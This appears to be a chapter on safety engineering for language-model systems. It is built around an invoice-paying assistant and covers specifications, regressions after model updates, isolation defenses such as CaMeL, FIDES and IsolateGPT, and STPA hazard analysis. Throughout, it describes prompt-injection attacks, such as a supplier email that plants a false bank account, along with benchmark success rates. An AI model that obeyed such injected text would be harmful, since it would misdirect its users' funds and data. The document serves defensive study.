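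Experimenters have observed failures of this type in real hardware. The remedy Kopetz and Bauer describe is an independent guardian that reshapes each signal in transit, so that receivers don't have to judge borderline ones.

Text leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An assistant might note that an invoice is "fine to pay once Anna is back". A program that schedules payments could read this as approval and the auditors' program could read it as refusal, without either breaking a rule. The equivalent of the guardian would be a single yes-or-no field, filled in once before any other program reads the note.

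### A new model in the accounts department

Suppose the payment request has a reference field, which the documentation describes as text of up to 140 characters. For a year the assistant has written references like "Invoice 4471, printer paper". Somebody in the department wrote a script that reads the first number in the reference and marks the invoice with that number as paid.

The company that supplies the model then releases a new version, and the assistant starts writing "40 boxes of printer paper, invoice 4471". The request is valid and the money goes to the right account. But the script looks for invoice 40, finds nothing, and leaves invoice 4471 open. A week later the assistant finds invoice 4471 still open and pays it again.

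The documented guarantees have not changed, and the reference is still text of up to 140 characters. The script's author relied on undocumented behaviour of the old model, as Hyrum's law predicts somebody would.

Model updates can break behaviour that used to work. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared how well successive versions of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 met requirements that the prompt either stated or left out. Most updates changed little or helped, but performance fell in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text than a version dated less than three months earlier. This is good evidence for writing requirements down, although performance also fell on some stated requirements.

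Those models are now old. A more recent study, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), tested what happens when a developer changes only the name of the model in an existing system that judges how well documents match a search. Small updates within a generation tended to be more stable than larger ones, and regressions became rarer as one line of models matured. One of the two prompts tested produced far more regressions than the other for nearly every family of models. Going back to the old model is not a safe fallback, because reversing a successful upgrade can break more cases than the upgrade did.

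An average score can hide these failures. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that average accuracy can rise even when the new model fails on cases the old one got right. No single warning sign worked for identifying those cases on all six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new models' probabilities worked better on code and harder mathematics.

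Because outputs vary from run to run, an answer that changes from right to wrong may have changed by chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which running each item once missed 42% of the items whose results had reliably changed. Its own design uses 50 runs per item, which makes a thorough comparison expensive. Customers often can't avoid the problem by keeping their current model, since suppliers retire old models on a published schedule.

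Suppliers could reduce the burden by documenting behaviour as well as format. They rarely do so now, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). Their release notes seldom disclose regressions or state which earlier version a model behaves like.

Customers can make a similar mistake by treating the model's version as just a setting. Shaw recalls that in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by distributing a flawed configuration file. In her paraphrase of the company's initial analysis, CrowdStrike had validated its last code release months earlier and sent out only data that night.

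### Checking the answer

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for repairing specifications in *Specifications*. They separate a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to tell whether an answer is right. The instruction "solve *x*³ − *x* = 0" provides both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear question, but the person asking may be unable to tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong. A request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style is vague about both the task and how to judge the result.

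For containment, the solution specification is the more valuable of the two. A check on the output works without any guarantee about the model. The payment service's new rule would be:

for every request *y*, if the service pays *y*, then the account in *y* is the account on record for that supplier

As with the 10,000-euro limit, an engineer can establish this by reading the code. The rule holds whatever a supplier writes in an email, even after a model update. In the terms of assume-guarantee reasoning, the payment service's guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the model. It does depend on the assumption that the records are right, so the assistant must not be able to edit them. The drawback is that a supplier that really has changed banks won't receive its money until a person updates the record.

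Stoica and colleagues apply the same approach to failures that made the news. A Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1, and a rule about minimum prices would have caught the offer. Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's incorrect version of a refund policy. Checking an answer against a policy takes more interpretation than comparing two numbers, but the policy is at least written down.

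Another tool is structured outputs, where software around the model forces each answer to fit a schema, a list of named fields and the type of value each may hold. If the invoice number had its own field, the bookkeeping script would no longer have to search for it in a sentence, so a change in the model's phrasing wouldn't affect the script.

Engineers can also check some answers by executing them. They can run a generated program on test cases, try a risky action in a copy of the system, or keep a log so they can undo it. The accounts department could have the assistant prepare a day's payments in a copy of the ledger, then compare the totals before releasing any money, which would be hard to recover afterwards.

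Some proposed tools improve the user's instruction. If a user asks for a program that counts the word "The" in a file, some of the programs a model writes may also count "the" and others may not. A tool can reveal this ambiguity by generating several programs and comparing their results, and the user can then clarify the instruction.

A specification can also allow outputs to vary. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a queue in which customers arrive at random. Its specification can be exact about average waiting times, and engineers can check statistically whether the queue meets it. A company could likewise specify how often its assistant may refer a payment to a person unnecessarily, then measure the rate.

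### A contract for a camera

Nobody can write a rule for deciding which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so a learned detector's output is much harder to check than an account number. Engineers can still use a contract, a set of assumptions and guarantees, to work out what the rest of the system needs from the detector.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is 20² / (2 × 5), or 40 metres. If half a second passes between the detector's report and the start of braking, the car covers another 10 metres. The conventional brake controller can therefore guarantee to stop in time if the detector reports a stationary obstacle while it is still at least 50 metres away.

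If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the car moves 2 metres between pictures. If the first clear view comes at 60 metres, the detector gets five chances before the limit, at 60, 58, 56, 54 and 52 metres. One report is enough, which is a much weaker requirement than being right about every picture.

If misses were independent, a detector that misses the obstacle in 5% of pictures would miss it in all five with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. They probably aren't independent, because fog or an unusual coat will affect all five pictures. In the worst case, the detector misses the obstacle in all five or in none, and the probability of missing it in all five is 5%. The contract doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth, but it does show that engineers need to measure how often the detector misses five times in a row, rather than its average miss rate per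 picture.

The proof about the brakes is then sound, and the remaining doubt is whether its assumptions hold in practice, which Kopetz calls assumption coverage. That doubt could be large, because the engineers have to estimate the chance of five misses from test pictures that may not include the fog or the coat.

### Where the rules run out

Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that a schema mostly captures the form of an output and not its meaning. After the next update, the assistant might put the purchase order number in the field for the invoice number. Both are whole numbers, so the request would still fit the schema. The team can add a rule that the invoice must exist, belong to this supplier, be unpaid and match the amount. That would catch most such errors, but the team can only write rules for mistakes it has thought of. Rules about requests also can't catch an invoice that the assistant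 wrongly ignores, because there is no request to check. To find it, the team would need a separate check on the whole ledger.

Kästner and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, which is that developers often use machine learning because they have no specification. If the accounts team could state exactly how to interpret any supplier's email, they could write a conventional program to do it. The rules therefore work best on the parts of the job that a conventional program could nearly handle, such as account numbers and amounts. They help much less with judging whether a supplier's complaint is justified, on which two careful people might disagree.

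A team might use a large set of test examples as its specification instead, but many different models can pass the same test. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, use "underspecification" to mean the gap between what developers want and what their training and testing enforce. Their group at Google trained fifty image classifiers on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting settings and the order of the examples. All fifty did about equally well on the standard test, but on some tests using pictures with common defects such as blur, their scores varied by orders of magnitude more. The group found a similar problem in models that look for eye disease in photographs, where the choice of seed affected performance on images from a new type of camera more than the standard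 test had suggested.

An acceptance test covers only the behaviour it checks. D'Amour and Heller recommend writing stress tests for each requirement that matters, such as working with a new camera, and they expect that developers will have to keep revising these tests as requirements and the world change.

Some requirements are hard to write down because the people who know them can't easily put them into words. Shaw visited a chemical company that had just built a central control room to monitor its whole plant, but the room gave less control than the managers had expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble by noticing new smells or changes in sound as they walked around the plant, and they couldn't do that from the control room. A specification of their job based on the instrument readings would have left this out.

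### Lessons from telephone features

Kästner and colleagues point out that working programmers almost never have the formal specifications found in textbooks. Most specifications are informal documents that cover part of the behaviour, and many exist only in somebody's head. Large software systems mostly work anyway. A learned component therefore differs from ordinary software in degree, and engineers have decades of experience with components that meet their own specifications but misbehave together.

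That experience began largely with telephones. In the early 1990s, phone companies were adding features such as call forwarding and call waiting, which different teams had developed separately. When a call reached a busy line, both features were set up to handle it. Engineers called this the feature interaction problem.

In the blogging software WordPress, one add-on replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it breaks the weather code by replacing its last two characters. Neither author could easily have prevented this with a better specification without considering every other add-on that a blogger might install.

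Some engineering methods for such problems transfer well. One is to test each component's contribution inside the whole system, for example by checking that the weather code still works with other add-ons installed. The accounts team could do the same by giving the assistant a known invoice and checking that it requests the right payment whatever other emails are in its context. Engineers also go through components in pairs, looking for shared resources and conflicting goals. Baidu's Apollo self-driving system combined 18 learned models, which makes 153 pairs, few enough for a careful team to check. But checking pairs requires a list of things that might interact, so it suits the tools and data fields around a language model much better than the text going into it.

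Default resolutions avoid the need for a list. If a car's cruise control, emergency braking and map each propose a different speed, the car can always take the lowest, whatever caused the disagreement. The accounts department could hold any payment for which two sources give different account numbers. A default like this depends on knowing which option is safe, and Kästner and colleagues note that engineers usually have to design it for one particular problem. A picture caption or a contract summary has no obvious equivalent of the lowest speed.

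They think preparing for interactions that nobody has predicted is probably the most powerful strategy. Defaults handle these interactions when they occur, and isolating the components prevents some of them.

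## The case for isolating the model

Isolating a model means using controls outside it to limit what it can read, change and send. Advocates of isolation argue that because nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave in every context, a system's safety shouldn't depend on such a guarantee. They say engineers should assume that the model may output anything, and build the surrounding software so that even the worst output does only tolerable damage.

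Lala and Harper took much the same approach to aircraft computers, preferring to allow for any failure rather than prove that only the expected ones would occur. A proof that a language model will fail only in expected ways looks much further off. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, or put a filter in front of it, but these defences only make an attack less likely to succeed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time, and twelve other defences with similar ease.

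Telling the model how to behave is weaker still. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word "harness" for all the code that runs between calls to the model. It cites an examination of the rule files people write for agents, in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness, so the model could read those rules but nothing enforced them.

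### Permissions, sandboxes and spending limits

Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its job requires. The accounts assistant needs to read supplier records, but not to edit them, add suppliers or email people outside the company. A sandbox enforces some of these limits. It is a closed environment in which the operating system controls which files and network addresses a program can reach. If the assistant's sandbox connects only to the mail, records and payment services, no email can make the assistant upload the supplier list to a website.

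Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting such limits. The sandbox sits inside restrictions on files, then the network, then the number of requests, and finally spending. The outer limits are meant to contain the damage from anything the inner ones let through, and engineers can calculate the maximum. Suppose the payment service accepts 30 requests an hour and allows payments of up to 10,000 euros without approval. A malfunctioning assistant could then spend 300,000 euros an hour. With a cap of 25,000 euros a day, it could spend only that much before somebody had to step in. This is the failure's blast radius, the part of a system, its users or the outside world that one failure can affect.

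Tight limits can also give an agent more freedom inside them. Huang and Zhou cite Codex CLI, a coding agent that can run in a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage it can do. They think the hard part is finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job.

### Eight workers and 28 pairs

Operators of online services can also shrink the blast radius by choosing which customers share machines. Suppose a software company runs the accounts assistant for many customers on eight workers (computers that process requests). One customer uploads a file that crashes any worker that opens it, and the system retries the request on another worker after each crash. If every customer can use every worker, the retries may bring down all eight.

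The company could divide the workers into four fixed groups of two and assign each customer to a group. The bad file would then cut off one group's customers, or 25% of the total if customers are spread evenly.

Shuffle sharding instead gives each customer one of the (8 × 7) / 2 = 28 possible pairs of workers. When the file crashes both workers in one pair, the effect on the 28 pairs is as follows.

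| Workers lost | Number of pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% |
| One | 2 × 6 = 12 | 42.9% |
| Neither | (6 × 5) / 2 = 15 | 53.6% |

Only 1 pair in 28 is fully cut off. Customers on the 12 pairs that lose one worker can keep using the other if their requests switch over and the surviving worker can handle the extra load. More customers may notice some slowness than with fixed groups, but far fewer lose the service. The advantage grows quickly with size, since 20 workers with four assigned to each customer give 4,845 combinations.

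The arithmetic assumes the bad input comes from one customer. If a supplier sends the same file to customers on every pair, all eight workers crash. Shuffle sharding also doesn't stop a payment request with the wrong account number, which doesn't crash any worker.

### A separate model for each application

Chatbots can use apps from outside developers, for example to book flights or read email. Each developer describes their app to the model in ordinary language. In the usual design, the descriptions and data of every app go into one shared context, so any app can influence how the model uses the others.

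In *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), each app runs in its own process with its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and passes it the data it needs. Apps can communicate only through the hub, in formats declared in advance and with the user's permission. Conventional programs carry the messages, because text that might mislead a language model can't redirect a program that only checks the format and forwards the contents.

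The team ran 1,598 attacks on this system and on a version without isolation. 20.2% succeeded without isolation, while 7.6% reached a permission request to the user with it. Every such request included a warning, so an attack could succeed only if the user approved the request despite the warning.

Isolation also helped when no attacker was involved. In one test, a user told a medical app about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The system without isolation passed the medical details to the travel app, while IsolateGPT asked the user first. In another test, a user with a fiction-writing app and a symptom checker reported fatigue and pain. Without isolation, the shared context led the system to mix a story with a diagnosis, while IsolateGPT used only the symptom checker.

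Wu's team excluded harm within a single app from its scope. If the accounts assistant reads the supplier's email and writes the payment request inside the same app, the false bank account still gets into the request.

### A planner that never reads the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the model that chooses actions from the text that might mislead it. It builds on an earlier proposal, the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between a planner and a "quarantined" model. Following Kolluri and colleagues' description of CaMeL and similar systems, the invoice would go through these steps:

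1. The planner sees the clerk's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the supplier's latest email, extract the invoice number and amount, find the matching order, and pay that amount to the account in the company's records.
2. Conventional software runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, a named slot that the planner can refer to without seeing the contents.
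3. The quarantined model reads the email and fills in the invoice number and the amount. It has no tools, so it can't take any action itself.
4. Each piece of data carries a label that records, for instance, whether it came from a trusted source. Anything derived from the email gets the email's label.
5. Before each tool runs, the software checks the labels against a policy. If the policy requires a trusted account number and this one came from the email, the software blocks the payment or refers it to a person.

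The line about a change of bank reaches only the quarantined model, after the planner has chosen the source of the account number. If the planner had chosen the email, the check in the last step would have caught the mistake. Nobody has to anticipate what a dishonest supplier might write. The quarantined model could still report the wrong amount, so the payment service should also compare the amount with the order.

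The drawback is that CaMeL's plan, as Kolluri and colleagues describe it, can't depend on what the tools return. A clerk could ask CaMeL to pay a particular invoice, but not to handle whatever suppliers have asked for today, because the planner would have to read their emails to choose the steps.

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software, with 36 goals an attacker might pursue. *AgentSys* (2026) compares several defences on it using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Without a defence, the agent completed 63.54% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, and 30.66% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL and IsolateGPT each stopped every attack but cut task completion by more than half.

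That result is surprising because IsolateGPT had matched the version without isolation in Wu and colleagues' own tests. Those tests used a different model (GPT-4) and different tasks (requests designed for apps). The comparison in *AgentSys* also comes from the developers of a competing design. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from defences of this type at up to 30%, citing the papers on CaMeL and FIDES.

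### Labels that limit what the agent may do next

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner revise its plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label with two parts to every piece of data. The first part says whether the data are trusted, and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The second part lists who may read the data. Someone may read a text derived from *x* and *y* only if they may read both:

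readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Anna, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the payroll, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES also labels the planner's context. Once the planner has read an untrusted email, FIDES treats everything it writes afterwards as untrusted, because nobody can reliably trace which part of a context affected an output. Before each tool call, conventional software applies two rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. Information may go only to people on its list of permitted readers, though a policy can waive this rule when a trusted context produced the request.

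Under these rules, reading one email could stop the assistant from doing anything useful for the rest of the session. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, but lets the planner choose how to use each one. The planner can pass the variable to a tool unread, query a quarantined model about it, or read it and become subject to the restrictions.

The software can restrict a question to a limited set of answers. If the planner asks whether the email contains an invoice, and the software accepts only yes or no, the supplier can influence the planner by at most one bit. A choice between four departments would allow two bits. Engineers could then examine every effect the email might have on the plan, as they can with an airspeed reading but not with free text. Costa and colleagues didn't include this feature in their AgentDojo tests.

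Those tests used GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows how much the checks limit the agents' ordinary work.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
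| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On a simple average of the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's score from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered some of the loss, reaching 50%.

The perfect security score depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a fair way to test whether the mechanism works when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of future attacks.

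### Five boundaries to defend

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and identifies five boundaries where isolation can fail. The accounts department has an example of each.

| Boundary | What isolation should ensure | In the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's text remains a request and doesn't gain the authority of the operator's instructions | A clerk can't raise the approval limit by asking |
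| Agent–tool | Tools extend what the agent can do without taking over its decisions | A comment in a supplier's record can't trigger a payment |
| Agent–execution | Something can check, delay or block a decision before it takes effect | The payment service checks each request before paying |
| Agent–agent | One agent's message doesn't automatically control another | A purchasing agent's "approved" doesn't count as a manager's approval |
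| System–environment | Emails, web pages and documents remain observations | The line about a new bank remains a claim by the supplier |

Information has to cross these boundaries for the system to work. Jing and colleagues count a crossing as a violation only if the information gains more trust, authority, capability or lasting influence than the interface allows. They classify a failure by the first boundary it violates. The false bank account failure starts at the system–environment boundary, even though the damage happens at the agent–execution boundary when the payment goes out.

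According to the survey, researchers have fairly mature tests for attacks at the user–agent and system–environment boundaries, but have done less systematic work on checking actions before they take effect, isolating agents from one another, repairing corrupted memory, and tracing failures that cross several boundaries. CaMeL and FIDES mainly defend against hostile text from the environment. Their designers assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, so they do not claim to prevent attacks that use a malicious tool description.

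### Wrong actions that the rules permit

An isolated assistant can still pay an invoice twice, or pay for printer paper that never arrived, because it has permission to pay known suppliers and the money would go to the right account in either case. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks can't catch invented facts or misunderstood tasks.

Attackers can also work within the permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests limits on the types of action an agent may take, lists 14 cases in which the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task. For example, if the user has asked the assistant to change a scheduled payment, a rule that allows such changes also allows the attacker's change.

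One of Costa and colleagues' tests shows how an agent can follow the rules without doing the job properly. The user asked it to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent judged one transaction suspicious from its large amount alone and changed the password without opening the description. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the agent had broken no rule, but it had not checked evidence that a careful person would have looked at.

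Defenders of isolation reply that they never meant it to replace every other check. It removes a class of failures completely, so people can concentrate on the rest. Even where a harmful action is permitted, the rule about readers may limit its effect, since an assistant that writes a misleading summary still can't send it to anyone outside the list of permitted readers. The daily spending cap may also limit the effect of a harmful action.

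### The cost in usefulness

Isolation blocks some of the work people want done. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user often asks the agent to read a file and follow what it says, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment, as its designers intended. Much of an accounts assistant's work is like this. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of the banking tasks as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

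Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it compares an isolated agent working alone with an unprotected agent that can act freely, although a company would normally require a person to approve the latter's important actions. They therefore ran the agents on OpenAI's o3-mini and counted the approvals each needed in the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average. Adding label checks, so that the agent asked only when an action failed a check, reduced this to 32.4 without reducing the number of tasks completed. FIDES needed 18.8.

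Isolation makes agents more useful, measured by the share of tasks they finish without any approval. The ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the tasks this way, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Kolluri's team also built Prudentia, a version whose planner is given the rules and designed to avoid breaking them, and it finished 59.1%.

Prudentia can also ask a person to approve a source instead of each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten invoices to pay, the clerk can approve the email once instead of approving ten payments. But the clerk then has to read the whole email carefully, because approving it also approves any line they miss.

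The argument is strongest for companies that require approvals, and weaker for one that lets its agent run unsupervised and would see isolation only as a loss. Better models should narrow the gap for both. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, largely because o1 handled hidden variables better.

Other designers have loosened the restrictions. *AgentSys* reports that its agent completed 64.36% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, while 0.78% of attacks succeeded. *ATrust* (2026), which widens what the agent may trust as a task proceeds, reports a loss of only 1.67% in ordinary use and a drop in successful attacks from 50.19% to 3.61%. These are good results, but neither system matches the perfect record of the stricter ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.78% chance of success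 on each would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

### Mistakes in the enforcing layer

Isolating the model means that the software around it, rather than the model, must be shown to be secure, and that software can also have flaws. Costa and colleagues cite an earlier system, f-secure. Its designers proved that untrusted data could not compromise its plans, but the working version let untrusted data influence them indirectly.

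FIDES's confidentiality guarantee covers only direct flows of information. An outsider who can see which tools the agent uses, or in what order, may still infer something about the data behind its choices. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but once the agent had read something confidential, that guarantee would essentially have barred it from any action an outsider could observe.

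The labels can be lost during long tasks. When a context grows too long, the harness condenses older material into a summary, and it may also merge notes from earlier sessions. A supplier's claim to have changed banks might survive as a plain statement of the new account number, with nothing to show that it came from an email. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of model and memory system. In 48 combinations, merged memories lost the limits on how far the agent should rely on them. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

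Keeping every label means that one untrusted email makes a whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or leaving untrusted results in variables.

Users are part of the enforcing layer whenever the software asks for their approval. IsolateGPT depends on them to refuse suspicious requests. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking, but the researchers assume in their own experiments that the user always stops a harmful action.

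The defenders' best reply is that an enforcing layer is at least conventional software, which engineers can check by reading the code. Shah and Kathrotia recommend fixed checks of this kind wherever possible. Where a check needs a model's judgement, the model can extract the relevant facts and leave the decision to a fixed rule. The extracted facts may still be wrong. Their scheme also assumes that no attacker has altered the harness, so engineers have to protect the harness by other means.

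## The case for analysing the whole system

The payment service's account check relies on a clerk to update the company's records when a supplier changes banks. Improving the payment service's specification or isolating the assistant doesn't determine how the clerk decides whether the change is genuine. Advocates of whole-system analysis look for danger in arrangements like this, where every part can do its job and the company can still lose money.

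The view owes most to Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), she urges engineers to shift their focus from making components more reliable to enforcing constraints on how the system behaves. She regards safety as an emergent property, which arises from how components interact and can't be found by examining them one at a time.

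### Accidents in which nothing broke

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which it is hard to name a component that failed. The Mars Polar Lander slowed its descent with engines, and its software had to switch them off as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. As expected, the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software wasn't supposed to be running at that stage, but engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. Because of the false signals, the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

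In another case, thrust reversers contributed to a crash by staying locked, which seems like their safe state. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the switches that detect weight on the wheels from activating, so the reversers stayed locked, as designed. The pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

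Leveson and Thomas argue that traditional hazard analysis misses such cases because it examines components separately and then combines the results. This method works if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the system, aren't subject to feedback loops, and interact in ways that engineers can examine one pair at a time. A language model doesn't meet the second condition, because putting it into a larger system changes its context and therefore its behaviour.

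In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a traditional method, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that engineers developed FMEA for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at measurable rates. Software failures come from the design, and only changing the design removes them.

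Khlaaf also distinguishes between what a system is for and what makes it safe. A self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. It could meet this requirement dangerously by cutting in front of a cyclist, so it needs a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

### STPA in the accounts department

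Leveson's method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The engineering body SAE International published a standard for it in 2025. STPA has four steps, which the accounts department can apply to its invoice assistant.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as paying money to a thief. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss when conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the company's records list the wrong account number for a supplier. If an invoice falls due before anyone notices, the company loses the money. The analysts negate the hazard to get the constraint that the account on record must always belong to the supplier.

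In the second step they draw the control structure, which shows who or what instructs what, and what information comes back. The clerk instructs the assistant and updates the supplier records. The assistant sends requests to the payment service, which instructs the bank. Suppose that when the payment service holds a request because the account numbers differ, the clerk receives a notice with a short explanation written by the assistant. Under the department's procedure, the clerk should update the record if the supplier has reported a change. Analysts call the clerk's beliefs about the situation a process model, and here those beliefs come largely from the assistant's explanation.

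The third step is to consider four ways in which each instruction, or control action, could be unsafe. The clerk's power to change an account number might be unsafe in the following ways.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The supplier has closed its old account, and the clerk leaves the old number in place |
| Taken when it causes a hazard | The clerk enters a new number although the supplier hasn't changed banks |
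| Too early, too late or out of order | The clerk enters the new number before the account has opened |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Doesn't apply to a single change, but a clerk could lift a hold on payments too soon |

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about, and how a safe action might fail to have its effect. A formal version of this step, from Leveson's co-author John Thomas, has analysts work round the control loop. Applied to the false account number, it gives four kinds of scenario:

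1. The clerk has correct information and still acts wrongly. The notice shows that the email came from an unfamiliar address, but it is the end of the quarter and the clerk approves the change anyway.
2. The clerk acts on wrong information. The assistant explains that the supplier has given notice of a new account, because the email makes that claim.
3. The clerk acts correctly, but the instruction doesn't get through. The clerk restores the old number, but the payment service is still using last night's copy of the records.
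4. The instruction gets through and doesn't have the intended effect. The clerk cancels the payment after the bank has sent the money.

In the second scenario, every component meets its specification. The payment service refused a request that didn't match the records. The assistant accurately reported what the email claimed. The records service accepted a change from a clerk who had the authority to make it and followed the procedure. The assistant has no permission to edit the records, but the extra line in the email led the clerk to change them. The next payment request passes the account check, which would now block a payment to the supplier's real account.

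A component-by-component analysis might list a payment service that skips the comparison, or a clerk who mistypes a number. It would have no entry for this scenario, because every component meets its specification. The remedy is a constraint on the whole system. Nobody may change an account number until someone has confirmed the change by a route the email can't influence, such as calling the phone number already on file.

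An experienced bookkeeper would probably recognise this fraud without drawing a diagram. STPA gives people without that experience a routine for finding it, because it requires them to ask where each controller gets its information. It also suits language models in one respect, because analysts can ask what happens if the assistant's explanation is wrong without first listing all the emails that might make it wrong.

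### Requirements and the 737 MAX

John Rushby, who proposed the scheme for certifying software components separately, has more recently emphasised the work that comes before verification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps:

1. Engineers describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the people involved and the ways sensors fail.
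2. They state what the system must do, such as hold a set altitude.
3. They look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. They write safety requirements, including how rarely each kind of failure may occur.
5. They validate the requirements, which means checking that these deal with all the hazards.
6. They specify how the system will work.
7. They build it and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
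8. They assemble the evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough to use.

Engineers have to repeat some of these steps because protective measures can create new hazards. If they add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, they must also consider what happens when that system fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have traced all of them to the validation of requirements. They presumably mean accidents involving aircraft systems rather than pilot error alone, and they cite no source or count. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Its MCAS software could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards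 of a fault in a single sensor. MCAS could therefore follow its requirements correctly and still push the nose down in response to a false reading.

If the claim is right, it supports Leveson, but it doesn't make verification less important. Aviation may have avoided accidents caused by poor verification because the industry pays for slow code reviews and tests. Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect the same from AI. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any learned component because engineers don't understand in detail how it works. For a general-purpose model, steps 1 to 5 fall to whoever builds the application, since the model's developer doesn't know where people will use it. The accounts department would have to do its own hazard analysis, and it may have no one who has done one before.

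Bloomfield and Rushby also worry that people draw the boundary of an AI system too narrowly, around the algorithm, when the service also depends on its users, its operators and the way it receives updates. They found that much of the discussion of AI assurance concerned the general quality of the software, with too little attention to the hazards of a particular use.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), warn that a boundary around the model can also hide what is inside it. They argue that treating a large model as one component collapses a vast array of components, inputs and human decisions into one box, which only makes it seem that there are fewer interactions to worry about. The assistant's explanation of the bank change, for example, depends on the text in its training data, the preferences of the people who rated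 its answers, the operator's instructions and the emails in its context. A diagram with a single box marked "assistant" shows none of these, and the STPA diagram of the accounts department has the same defect.

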